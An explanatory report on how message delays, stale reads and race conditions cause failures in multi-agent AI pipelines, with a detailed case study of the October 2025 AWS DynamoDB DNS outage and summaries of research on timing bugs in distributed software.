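# Message delays and stale information as causes of failure in multi-agent AI pipelines

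## How information goes out of date between agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a command on a server. Companies and researchers increasingly run several agents together. In a pipeline, one agent's output becomes another's input. Often the agents also read and change the same files, databases or live systems (their shared state). They mostly work asynchronously, meaning that one agent sends a message and carries on, and the other reads it when it next checks for messages. Such a system can fail even when every agent reasons correctly, because a message arrives late or a fact changes after an agent reads it but before it acts on it.

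A small bicycle shop might use three agents. A stock agent reads the warehouse table and reports what is on the shelf, and two sales agents answer customers and confirm orders. At 10:00 the stock agent correctly reports one red bicycle. The first sales agent takes that report and spends three minutes on an offer for a customer who also wants a helmet. At 10:01 the second sales agent sells the bicycle to somebody else. At 10:03 the first sales agent confirms its own order, so the shop has sold one bicycle twice. No agent misread anything, but the report had become stale information, correct when the stock agent sent it but no longer a match for the warehouse. This is a race condition, because the outcome depended on the order in which overlapping actions took effect. It is also a silent failure, because no error appeared at the time, and the shop will probably learn of the problem from the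 customer.

### Late, lost, out of order, or changed since

It is tempting to file all such trouble under "communication", but four different things can go wrong and they need different remedies.

A late message is correct and complete but arrives after the receiver needed it. Suppose a stock agent sends a "sold" notice at 10:01, but it sits in a queue until 10:04, after a sales agent has confirmed an order for the item. The message delay, the time between sending a message and the receiver being able to use it, is three minutes. A lost message never arrives, so waiting longer doesn't help. Some part of the system has to detect that it is missing and send it again.

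Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. The stock agent sends "sold" after the sale and "available" if the buyer returns the bicycle. If "available" arrives first, the sales agent takes "sold" as the latest status and turns people away from a bicycle that is in the shop. This can happen even when the messages arrive within a second of each other. Numbering the messages consecutively would prevent the mistake.

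An agent's information can go out of date without any message being involved, because the state can change after the agent reads it. A sales agent that queries the warehouse table directly gets the correct answer, but that answer can become outdated while the agent writes its offer. A faster network would not prevent this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a programming example in which agent A reads a file and starts writing code that calls one of its functions, while agent B renames the function. Both agents have done their tasks properly, but the program no longer runs.

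The categories can overlap in a single incident. Yang and colleagues describe a "stale correction", in which one agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* that reliable delivery does not remove the problem, because an update may arrive after the receiving agent has reasoned from the old state.

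### Order without a common clock

Judging whether a report is out of date requires knowing the order of events, and events on separate computers sometimes have no definite order. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines a relation called "happened before" without using clock time. Event a happened before event b if both occur in the same process and a comes first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. In effect, this means that a could have influenced b. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. In the shop, the second agent's sale and the first agent's work on its offer are concurrent because no message had passed from one to the other.

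Wall clocks drift, so they can't reliably show the order of events across machines. Lamport's logical clocks use a counter in each process instead. A process raises its counter between events and stamps the value on every message it sends, and the receiver moves its own counter past the stamp. If one event could have affected another, it always has the lower number. But a lower number does not show that the later writer had seen the earlier write. Version vectors can show this because they keep a separate counter for each writer. If each of two versions is ahead of the other in some counter, their writers worked without seeing each other's changes. Distributed databases have used version vectors for decades. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026), a distributed-systems researcher who builds an app with coding agents, found no equivalent in the agent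 frameworks he looked at.

Many agent systems have a central dispatcher, but Lamport shows that granting requests in order of arrival does not ensure they are granted in the order they were made. Suppose process 1 sends a request to the dispatcher and then a message to process 2. Process 2 reads the message and sends its own request, which can reach the dispatcher first. Logical clocks solve this problem because every step passed through the system, but they can't account for communication outside it. In another of Lamport's examples, someone enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request may well get the lower timestamp because the clocks did not record the phone call. Agent systems have many such outside channels, such as a person who reads one agent's output and types a remark to another.

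### What a reply proves

The obvious way to handle lost messages is to require an acknowledgment, a reply confirming that a message arrived or, in a stronger form, that the receiver understood it or acted on it. The two generals problem, which Jim Gray posed in 1978, concerns how much certainty such replies can give. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version in which two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley that holds the enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. General A sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without a confirmation from B. B knows this, and so will not attack without hearing that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

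No finite number of confirmations is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. If some exchange were enough, there would be a shortest one. The general who sends its last message attacks without learning whether that message arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack whether or not it arrives. A shorter exchange without that message would therefore also work, which is a contradiction. The shortest exchange can't have zero messages either, because B would then never have heard of the plan.

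The result rules out guaranteed joint action over an unreliable channel, but acknowledgments are still useful, because a single reply is enough for A to know that B has the message. Halpern and Moses describe how each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge (B knows, A knows that B knows, and so on), while a guaranteed joint attack would require every level at once. The nearest case in a pipeline is a handover, where agent A must stop work on a job exactly when agent B starts. Whichever agent sends the last confirmation can't know whether it arrived, so the designer has to choose whether a lost message will lead to both agents doing the job or neither doing it.

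A missing reply is even harder to interpret. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group of processes that must agree on a single bit. Every message arrives intact and exactly once, but there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs. The processes also have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use a timeout, a waiting time after which a sender treats a missing reply as a failure. Under these conditions, no process can distinguish a dead partner from a slow one. The paper proves that no protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without notice.

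The proof has two steps. First, some starting position always leaves both outcomes possible. Second, for any such undecided position and any message now due, some ordering of events delivers that message and still leaves both outcomes open. Repeating the second step produces a run in which every message arrives, every process keeps working, and the group never decides. Fischer and colleagues added that such problems can still be solved in practice. Doing so requires assumptions about timing or a weaker guarantee, such as a decision with probability 1.

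A timeout is an assumption about how long a working agent takes to respond, and it can be wrong. Lamport remarked that a user can tell a system has crashed only because the answer has taken too long. For ordinary software, "too long" might be a few seconds, but an agent that has been silent for four minutes may have crashed or may be most of the way through a hard problem. If the timeout is short, the pipeline will sometimes treat an agent as crashed when it is still going to act, while a long timeout leaves the rest of the pipeline idle.

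A reply may confirm that a message was delivered without confirming that the receiver acted on it. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) describe this problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a notice for every message it delivered to a computer, but applications found little use for these notices. The sending application needed to know whether the receiving application had acted on the message, and something could have gone wrong after delivery. Only the receiving application could send the acknowledgment the sender wanted, "I did it" or "I didn't." The paper's general point, called the end-to-end argument, is that certain checks can be complete only at the two ends, where the purpose of the exchange is known, and that checks at lower levels may save time but cannot replace them.

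Saltzer and colleagues gave an example from their own university, MIT. A network there checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied. Over time it corrupted many source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. Saltzer and colleagues recommend that the receiving program read the finished file back, compute a checksum and compare it with the sender's. Their argument can be taken a step further for stale information. The report "one red bicycle" can pass every checksum and be acknowledged promptly, but still be out of date by the time of the sale. Only a check against the warehouse at the moment of sale can show whether the bicycle is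 still there.

### Version numbers, locks, leases and safe repetition

Programmers have standard tools for these problems, most of them older than language models. A freshness check tests whether information is still current before a program acts on it. The most common form is the version check. Every change to a record raises its version number. A writer submits its change along with the version number it read, and the system rejects the write if that number differs from the record's current one. This prevents lost updates, in which one write silently erases another because both started from the same old version. Meiklejohn saw a lost update between two coding agents working in separate copies of his project. Each created a database change numbered 267, with different contents under the same file name, and the second overwrote the first without warning.

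A lock prevents the clash by making other agents that need a record wait while one agent holds the lock on it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classical ways to apply these ideas to a whole task instead of a single write. Under two-phase locking, a task locks everything it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Under optimistic concurrency control, a task runs without locks and keeps its changes in a private copy. At the end, the system checks whether anyone has overwritten what the task read, and if so, it discards the work and restarts the task. Both methods make a run serializable, meaning the result is the same as if the agents had run one after another in some order. The double sale in the bicycle shop was not serializable, because in either order the later agent would have found no bicycle left.

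An agent that crashes while holding a lock blocks every other agent permanently. The usual solution is a lease, a right that expires unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for keeping copies of files consistent. But a lease makes the system depend on timing again. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that obtains a lease and then freezes, for example because its runtime has stopped it to reclaim memory. The lease expires during the pause, but the program resumes with no sign that time has passed and writes to the file as though it still held the lease.

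A fencing token lets a resource reject writes from a client that has lost its lock. Each new holder of the lock receives a higher number and must present it with every write. In an example from the software maker Hazelcast's documentation, client 1 takes the lock with token 1, then pauses so long that it loses the lock. Client 2 takes the lock and passes its higher token to the resource, so when client 1 resumes and tries to write, the resource rejects the write. Expiry times alone are not enough because they depend on the physical clocks of both the lock service and the client, according to the documentation of etcd, a data store that offers time-limited leases. Fencing tokens don't depend on clocks, but the resource must be able to compare the numbers, and an email server or payment site may not support this.

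Timeouts can also cause duplicate requests. If a reply is merely slow, the sender may resend a request that the receiver has already carried out. Saltzer and colleagues note that the network cannot filter out such duplicates, because a new attempt by the application looks like a new message. Retrying is safer if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to 500 euros is idempotent, but adding an order to a list is not, unless each order carries an identifier that lets the receiver recognize a repeat. Retries also need a version check, because if somebody changes the price to 450 between the two attempts, the second attempt sets it back to 500.

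When a check fails, an agent can read again and redo its work, or it can escalate, which means stopping and passing the decision to a human or machine supervisor. None of the tools above determines which is right.

### How fast a reading goes stale

Engineers who study sensor networks have a direct measure of how old a receiver's knowledge is. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines this age as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the present time and u(t) is the timestamp of the newest update received. The age grows by one second per second between updates and drops to the new update's transit time on each arrival, so its graph has a sawtooth shape. If the stock agent reports every 60 seconds and each report takes 10 seconds to arrive, the age climbs from 10 to 70 seconds and averages 40.

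More frequent reports do not always help, because updates can pile up. Suppose the stock agent reports every 20 seconds and the sales agent processes one report a minute, in order of arrival. After an hour the sales agent has reached report number 60, which the stock agent sent 40 minutes earlier. Yates and colleagues point out that a lower sending rate can make the receiver's information fresher in such a case, although if the rate is too low, the information gets old between updates. Reading the newest report first and discarding the rest would also work, at least for status reports, but it would be a bad way to handle instructions.

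Age alone does not show whether a reading is wrong. A two-day-old copy of a street address is probably fine. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, who wanted to know how often a search engine should revisit web pages, supply the missing link. Assume that a fact changes at random moments, independently of one another, at an average rate r. The waiting time until the next change then has probability density r·exp(−rt), and adding this up from zero to t gives the probability that a reading of age t is out of date:

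P(out of date) = 1 − exp(−rt)

If a fact changes once every ten minutes on average, a database operation that reads and writes within 10 milliseconds has a risk of about 0.002%. An agent that reads the same fact and reasons for three minutes has a risk of about 26% (rt = 0.3). The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Age of the reading | One change per day | One change per ten minutes | One change per minute |
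|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.00001% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 10 seconds | 0.01% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 3 minutes | 0.2% | 26% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 2% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The formula can also be used to calculate how soon an agent must act to stay below a given risk. To keep the risk below 1% for a fact that changes every ten minutes, an agent must act within about six seconds of reading it. In a pipeline, the fact's age must be measured from the original reading, not from the last message. If the stock agent takes a minute to write its report, delivery takes ten seconds and the sales agent reasons for three minutes, the reading is 250 seconds old at the moment of sale and the risk is 34%. A sales agent that checks only the time of the message will underestimate the risk.

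Cho and Garcia-Molina also define "age" differently, as the time since the first change that the copy missed. By their definition, the three-minute-old reading has an expected age of about 24 seconds, because the original usually has not changed in three minutes. Their measure is closer to what a user cares about. However, the holder of a copy cannot compute its actual value without checking the original, whereas the age of information can be computed from a timestamp alone.

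Cho and Garcia-Molina found that their model, which assumes random, independent changes, was a good fit for data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. That assumption is more doubtful for agents on a common project, because they tend to work on the same things at the same time and changes come in bursts. A long-run average rate will then understate the risk of stale information while the agents are busy.

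### Why language-model agents are exposed

The difference between 0.002% and 26% comes entirely from the time between reading and acting. Yang and colleagues use the term "temporal asymmetry" for the gap between a model's reasoning, which takes seconds to minutes, and its tools, which finish in milliseconds. In Kleppmann's account, the program froze by accident while holding a lease, but an agent normally pauses that long between reading and writing.

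A value also stays in an agent's context after the agent reads it. The context is the text available to the model at each step, including its instructions and the results of earlier tool calls, and Lyu and colleagues explain that agent software normally only adds to it. If another agent then changes the value, the first agent keeps relying on the old one at every later step until something prompts it to read the value again or it receives notice of the change. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect on a live cluster of servers, where two agents each finished their own task correctly but together left a faulty program in place.

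Agents also tend to read widely, searching whole code repositories where a conventional program would fetch one record. If an agent relies on ten independent facts, each changing on average once every ten minutes, the chance that at least one is out of date after three minutes is 1 − exp(−3), or 95%. That figure overstates the harm, because many changes are irrelevant to the task. Lyu and colleagues give the example of another agent adding a line to a log file. But a mechanical check cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, so if it covers everything an agent has read, it will raise an alarm nearly every time. With the classical remedies, agents would hold locks for minutes where databases hold them for milliseconds, or discard minutes of reasoning on each optimistic retry.

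Free text also makes duplicate requests and outdated information harder to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that an agent's output is a random sample and that messages between agents follow no guaranteed format. A retry may therefore produce a slightly different request, which a duplicate filter will let through. An agent that shortens "one red bicycle at 10:00, version 41" to "the red bicycle is in stock" removes the time and version number that a freshness check would need.

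The share of failures in real agent systems that come from stale information is uncertain. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Cemri and colleagues that classed 36.9% of failures as "inter-agent misalignment", and they name stale reads and inconsistent state as the root cause. This seems to overstate the role of stale information. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary of the survey, the category also includes communication breakdowns and conflicting objectives, and an agent can misunderstand a message that is up to date. Timing alone could account for a good deal less than 36.9% of failures.

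## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: a freshness check that was itself out of date

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a race condition disrupted much of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents servers and databases to companies. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working and thousands of websites went down. The failure involved no language models, but the ordinary automation that caused it formed a pipeline in which one program wrote plans and three others carried them out. One of the three checked that its plan was current, was delayed, and then carried out the plan after it had become outdated.

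The outage began in Amazon's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The computer engineer Jacobson (2025) explained that the affected servers were still running but programs could not find them. Programs look up a server by name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address to connect to, but DNS had no address for DynamoDB in that region.

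### One Planner and three Enactors

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company keeps these addresses up to date. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. It periodically writes a new plan that lists which load balancers to use for each DynamoDB endpoint (a name customers connect to) and how much traffic each load balancer should get. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centers so that updates continue if one fails.

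Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a talk at the company's re:Invent conference. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan has its own set of DNS records, and each endpoint has a pointer to the set in use. To switch an endpoint to a new plan, an Enactor creates the new records and then redirects the pointer. One plan covers many endpoints, and the Enactor works through them in turn. It checks that its plan is newer than the one last applied, but only once, before it starts on the first endpoint.

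The Enactors also use a lock for each endpoint, so that only one Enactor can change it at a time. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors have to work when DynamoDB is down, so the team stored each lock in DNS itself, as a text record containing the holder's name and a time. Every batch of changes begins by deleting the lock record as the Enactor last saw it and creating it again with a new time. If another Enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and Route 53 cancels the whole batch. The locks worked as intended during the outage, but the lock record did not include a plan number, so it could not stop an Enactor from applying an older plan after a newer one.

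### How an old plan replaced a new one

The sequence below combines the two accounts and uses the plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration.

1. One Enactor picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts on the endpoints.
2. It repeatedly finds an endpoint locked, waits and tries again. Normally the Enactors lose out about equally often, but this time the same one lost several times in a row.
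3. Meanwhile the Planner writes many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint.
4. The faster Enactor begins its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. Without this step, the old records would eventually reach Route 53's limit.
5. The slow Enactor obtains the lock for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and redirects the pointer from plan 145 to plan 110.
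6. The clean-up deletes plan 110, which is now the active plan. The endpoint points to nothing.

The designers had expected that an older plan might sometimes replace a newer one, and accepted this because the next update would correct it. They had not expected a plan to be old enough for the clean-up to delete. How many generations behind a plan falls depends on the length of the delay and the rate at which new plans appear. If the Planner writes one plan a minute, an Enactor delayed by half an hour is 30 plans behind, but at one plan an hour it would be at most one behind. Howard said that most of the new plans came from added capacity and routine shifts of traffic, neither of which was urgent, and that with fewer plans the fault would have stayed hidden.

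AWS's written summary describes two Enactors interacting, while Howard described three: one cleaning up after plan 145, one installing plan 146 and the slow one still working on plan 110. Two are enough to produce the fault, as Younas (2025) showed in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. Younas built a simplified version with one Planner and two Enactors and had a program search the possible orderings of their steps. In the failing run, the faster Enactor applied plan 4 and began deleting old plans. It removed plans 1 and 2 but left plan 3, which was still recent enough to keep. The slower Enactor then made plan 3 active, and when the faster one returned to its clean-up, it deleted plan 3. Younas had no access to AWS's code, so the model shows that the published explanation is enough to account for the fault, but the real Enactors may have taken different steps.

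### Why the automation could not repair the damage

The Enactors constantly install new plans, so one of them should soon have replaced the empty record. But whenever an Enactor switched an endpoint to a new plan, it also updated a rollback record, which pointed to the previous plan so that operators could return to it. Both changes had to succeed together. Because the previous plan had been deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to. Howard said the team's code could not handle this, so none of the three Enactors could install another plan.

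*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!*, a programmer's critique of AWS's explanations, argues that this was the real bug and that the race only exposed it. If the accounts are right, an operator who accidentally deleted the active plan's records would have caused the same outage. According to the critique, a missing target also need not have stopped an Enactor, which could have copied the old name into the rollback record and moved on. AWS's explanations don't address this. The objection is a good one with respect to the length of the outage, and Howard agreed that the service would have recovered quickly if the Enactors had kept running, but the race still explains why the addresses disappeared that night.

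The failure was also hard to see from outside, because a program that looked up DynamoDB's address received a normal reply with no error code and no address in it.

### Fourteen and a half hours of recovery

DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but the knock-on effects lasted until the following afternoon. The table gives the main stages from AWS's summary, in Pacific time.

| Time | What happened |
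|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, October 19 | DynamoDB's main endpoint loses all its addresses |
| 12:38 AM, October 20 | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the DNS records; customers reconnect by 2:40 |
| 5:28 AM | New virtual servers can start again, many without working network connections |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings again reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
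| 1:50 PM | The virtual server service, EC2, recovers fully |
| 2:20 PM | The last container services recover and the event ends |

Some customers waited longer. AWS finished restoring the last affected clusters of Redshift, its data warehouse service, at 4:05 AM on October 21.

A coincidence caused part of the first delay. Gergely (2025) interviewed Gavin McCullagh, one of the engineers who responded, in *How AWS deals with a major outage*. A smaller network fault had begun seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts, and it seemed to explain them. The team worked on the network until 12:26 AM, when a message in the incident chat made them realize that something bigger was wrong. The DynamoDB team was also receiving hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but Howard said it took 15 minutes to find.

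The repair was slow because engineers had to do it by hand. They had never needed to overwrite these DNS records that way, and many of their tools relied on a working Enactor. They first forced the correct addresses into an internal network, which restored several AWS services. They then stopped the automation, deleted the broken pointer and created a new one to a backup set of records. Some customers still could not connect for up to 15 minutes because DNS servers also temporarily store "no such address" answers.

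### Leases that expired faster than the system could renew them

EC2's DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) holds a lease on each physical server and keeps it by checking in with the server every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so from 11:48 PM they failed and the leases gradually expired. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 would not start new ones on a physical server whose lease had expired.

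The problem continued after DynamoDB recovered. DWFM now had to obtain leases on a very large number of servers at once, and its attempts timed out before they could finish. The system then queued retries, which added to the load. AWS called the result "congestive collapse".

Waiting would not have helped. Suppose a manager can process 100 lease requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 500. If 5,000 requests arrive together, it completes the first 500, but every request it reaches after that has already expired and goes to the back of the queue. The manager stays fully occupied but makes no further progress, and the 500 leases it did obtain will soon need renewing as well.

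AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 AM, after several other attempts, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM machines, which emptied their queues. Discarding the queued requests was safe because a new request for the same lease would serve the same purpose. By 5:28 AM, every server in the region had a lease again.

### Health checks that ran before the network was ready

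A new virtual server needs network settings before it can communicate with other machines. A program called Network Manager sends out these settings. By the morning it had a large backlog, so virtual servers were starting well before their settings arrived.

This disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer service, which regularly tests its machines and removes any that fail. The service put new virtual servers into use before their settings had fully arrived, so some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the service repeatedly removed machines from DNS and put them back. The extra work slowed the testing system, and the delayed tests then triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of use. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

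The tests correctly found that a machine was unreachable, but they could not distinguish a broken machine from one still waiting for its settings. This is a practical case of the problem Fischer and colleagues analyzed, in which a slow process looks the same as a dead one. In this case, each virtual server could have sent an acknowledgment once its settings were in place, and the service could have waited for it before running the first test.

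### Would a better check have stopped the overwrite?

A version check inside the final write would have stopped the slow Enactor from applying its old plan. Suppose each endpoint had a text record with the number of the plan last applied to it. The slow Enactor would have read "145", compared it with its own 110 and discarded its plan. An Enactor with a newer plan would send one batch that deletes the old number, creates the new one and redirects the pointer. AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets*, the documentation for Route 53's update command, specifies that a deletion must match the record's existing values and that one invalid change cancels the batch. The write would therefore fail if another Enactor had changed the number after the read. The Enactor would then have to compare the numbers again, because if it only fetched the new value and resent its plan, an old plan would eventually overwrite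 a newer one.

The rule would add one read and two record changes for each endpoint. AWS's *Throttling for Amazon Route 53 API requests* lists the current customer limits as ten requests and 100 record changes a second, beyond short bursts. At the request limit, an Enactor would update five endpoints a second instead of ten. The DynamoDB team's limits may differ, but Howard said the team did not much care about the Enactors' throughput, so the slowdown seems acceptable. The rule would also be less convenient for operators. They can currently return to an old plan by redirecting one pointer, but a system that rejects older plans would reject that change too, unless the operator reissued the old plan under a new number.

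An ordinary fencing token would not have stopped the overwrite. It protects against the case Kleppmann described, where a program writes after losing its lock. The slow Enactor properly held the lock when it wrote, and as the latest holder it would have had the highest token, even though its plan was out of date. The plan number could serve as the token instead, but Route 53's update command can only test whether a value matches, not whether a number is higher. AWS could put another program in front of Route 53 to compare the numbers. Every DNS update would then depend on that program, and the team had built the Enactors to depend on as little as possible.

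Another option is to make an Enactor's whole job a single uninterrupted step, which is how Younas fixed the model. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) also found no race in a first version that treated an Enactor's work as one step. The race appeared once the work was split into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. But a single step makes other Enactors wait while one finishes. In the real system, it would mean holding a lock across all the endpoints, which Howard's team had considered and rejected as too complicated.

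DynamoDB would have stayed reachable if the clean-up had included a check that blocked the deletion of any plan an endpoint was using. The old plan would still have replaced the new one, but customers would have received somewhat outdated addresses instead of none, and most of those would probably have worked until the next update. This check, too, would have to be in the same batch as the deletion, or a plan could become active after the check and before the deletion.

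### What Amazon changed

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, finishing at 5:38 AM on October 20, before it knew exactly what had gone wrong. It could do this safely because existing DNS records keep working when nobody updates them and the team adds capacity long before it needs it. AWS promised to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on, but didn't say how it would do either. According to Howard, the team had a tested fix by October 22 and had installed it in all regions by October 28.

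The other announced changes address the later failures. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and slow incoming work in EC2's network systems based on the length of the queue. It also said it would build tests for the DWFM recovery process, which collapsed when it had to restore so many leases at once.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding such a race, and Howard said one might run a million times without producing the necessary order of events. After the outage, his team built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a program check every state the system can reach. The original design was correct, but the code had drifted from it in small details over the years, so a model made at the design stage would not have revealed the fault. The team used Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to help build the model, compare it with the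 code and search the logs. When asked which events led to the outage, the assistant picked out an anomaly at 11:49:33 PM, which was the first visible failure and not the cause of the outage.

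## What studies of distributed software found about timing bugs

The Amazon outage is a single case, so it can't show how common its pattern is. The best evidence on that comes from studies of conventional distributed software, meaning programs that run on many machines and coordinate by sending messages. These studies mostly use bug reports, which open-source projects publish with the developers' discussion and the fix. The parts of these systems exchange messages, keep copies of shared state and act on those copies, as agents do, although none of the systems contained a language model.

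### Messages that arrive at the wrong moment

In *TaxDC*, Leesatapornwongsa, Lukman and colleagues (2016) analyzed 104 timing bugs in four systems: the databases Cassandra and HBase, the data-processing framework Hadoop MapReduce, and ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate. They took a random sample from an existing database of bug reports from 2011 to 2014, after removing bugs that involved only one machine or lacked a clear description. For each bug, they reconstructed the steps and identified the smallest set of events whose order determined whether the bug appeared.

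Mistimed messages triggered 64% of the bugs. In 44% of the sample, a message arrived too early or too late relative to some other event. In 20%, it arrived in the middle of an operation that the programmers had treated as indivisible. Mistimed crashes and restarts triggered another 32%, and the remaining 4% needed both a mistimed message and a mistimed crash.

Three MapReduce bugs involved badly timed kill orders. In the first, one program told a worker machine to start a task, and soon afterwards a second program told the same worker to kill it. The kill order arrived first, so the worker ignored it because it had no such task yet, and then started the task. In the second, a manager sent a kill order to a backup copy of a task because the job was already complete, just as the backup copy was reporting its own completion. The second completion report caused an error. In the third, a kill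 order reached a worker while it was committing its results to shared storage. The half-finished commit stayed on record, so when the worker later reran the task, the system rejected the new commit as a duplicate and the job could never finish. A supervisor that cancels an agent halfway through a change could likewise leave a partial change that blocks a later attempt.

The timing was usually simple. In 92% of the bugs, only one event had to be mistimed, and over 90% involved no more than three messages, so a tester can often reproduce such a bug by delaying one message. But 63% also needed a fault such as a crash or a timeout, and the median bug took nine steps from start to failure. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues point out that complicated bugs are harder to fix and may therefore be missing from a collection of fixed ones, so the sample probably makes timing bugs look simpler than they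 are.

Nearly half of the bugs (47%) began with a silent error, such as a hang, a reply that never came or corrupted data. In the rest, a program raised an error or received a message it could recognize as wrong.

Most repairs of message-timing bugs changed how the receiver handled the mistimed message. Of the 68 repairs the study counts (a few bugs needed more than one), only 23 prevented the bad order, four of them by coordinating several machines. In the other 45, the receiver accepted the message using existing code in 18 cases, ignored it in 12, tried again later in four, and needed new logic in 11. The correct response depended on the message. The early kill order had to be retried once the task had started, while the late completion report could be dropped. An agent that receives a late message faces the same choice, and it can choose well only if the message shows which task and stage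 of work it refers to.

### When machines cannot reach each other

A network partition leaves machines running but unable to communicate with some of the others. For the machines involved, it is a message delay of minutes or hours with no indication of when it will end. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) covers 136 failures from 25 widely used systems. Of these, 88 came from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, a project that tests databases. The researchers found the other 32 with NEAT, a tool that cuts chosen network connections during a test.

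The most common problems were in leader election. Many of these systems keep several copies of their data and use one machine, the leader, to control changes. If a network partition cuts the leader off from most of the copies, the other machines elect a new one. The old leader continues to act as leader until it detects that it has lost its majority. In MongoDB, VoltDB and RethinkDB, the isolated leader could no longer change the data but still answered read requests from its own copy, so clients got stale information. Kleppmann's frozen program, which kept writing after its lease had expired, failed in much the same way.

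Other failures occurred because software treated a missing reply as proof of a crash. In MapReduce, a partition could separate the program running a job from the resource manager while both could still reach the workers. The program finished the job and returned the result, but the resource manager assumed it had died and started the job again, so the customer received two results. In the search engine Elasticsearch, a machine could complete a write but fail to return the acknowledgment. The customer then saw an error, and if they repeated the request, Elasticsearch carried it out twice. Saltzer and colleagues described this duplicate-request problem in 1984, and it still occurred in software from the 2010s.

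The MapReduce case is a partial partition, in which two groups of machines can't reach each other but a third group can reach both. Partial partitions caused 29% of the failures. They are confusing because part of the system keeps running normally while another part recovers from a crash that never happened. In a follow-up study of 12 systems, *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues found that a partial partition affecting a single machine could cause data loss. A team of agents could easily get into the same state if one agent stops receiving messages from the supervisor but can still use its tools.

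According to Alquraan and colleagues, 90% of the failures returned no error or warning to the customer, and the warnings in the other 10% gave no clear advice on what to do. In 21% of cases, the damage remained after the network recovered. The 90% can't be compared with the 47% from the other study, which counted the first error anywhere in the system, including errors no customer would see.

Alquraan and colleagues also classed about 80% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data. (Their system-by-system count gives 104 of 136, or 76%.) They contrast this with the 24% reported in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which randomly sampled 198 failures of all kinds from five systems. The gap is more striking because Alquraan and colleagues used the stricter definition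 of "catastrophic", but part of it comes from their own tests. Of the 32 failures they found with NEAT, 30 were catastrophic and 24 came from just two products, and a single design flaw could count several times if it broke several operations. Without those 32, the catastrophic share falls to 74 of 104, or 71%. That is still far above 24%, so partitions do seem to cause unusually serious failures, though the exact figure is unreliable.

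Most of these failures were also easy to reproduce. About 62% had no timing constraint beyond the order of events, and another 18% depended on a known interval, such as the three missed signals that make a leader step down. Only 7% were unpredictable. Three machines were enough to reproduce 83% of the failures.

### Why bug reports do not give a failure rate

Both studies could include only timing faults that somebody had noticed, connected to timing and reported. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues then kept only bugs that developers had fixed and described clearly. Alquraan and colleagues searched for phrases such as "network partition" and "split-brain", dropped tickets marked as minor, and excluded any failure that an ordinary crash could also cause.

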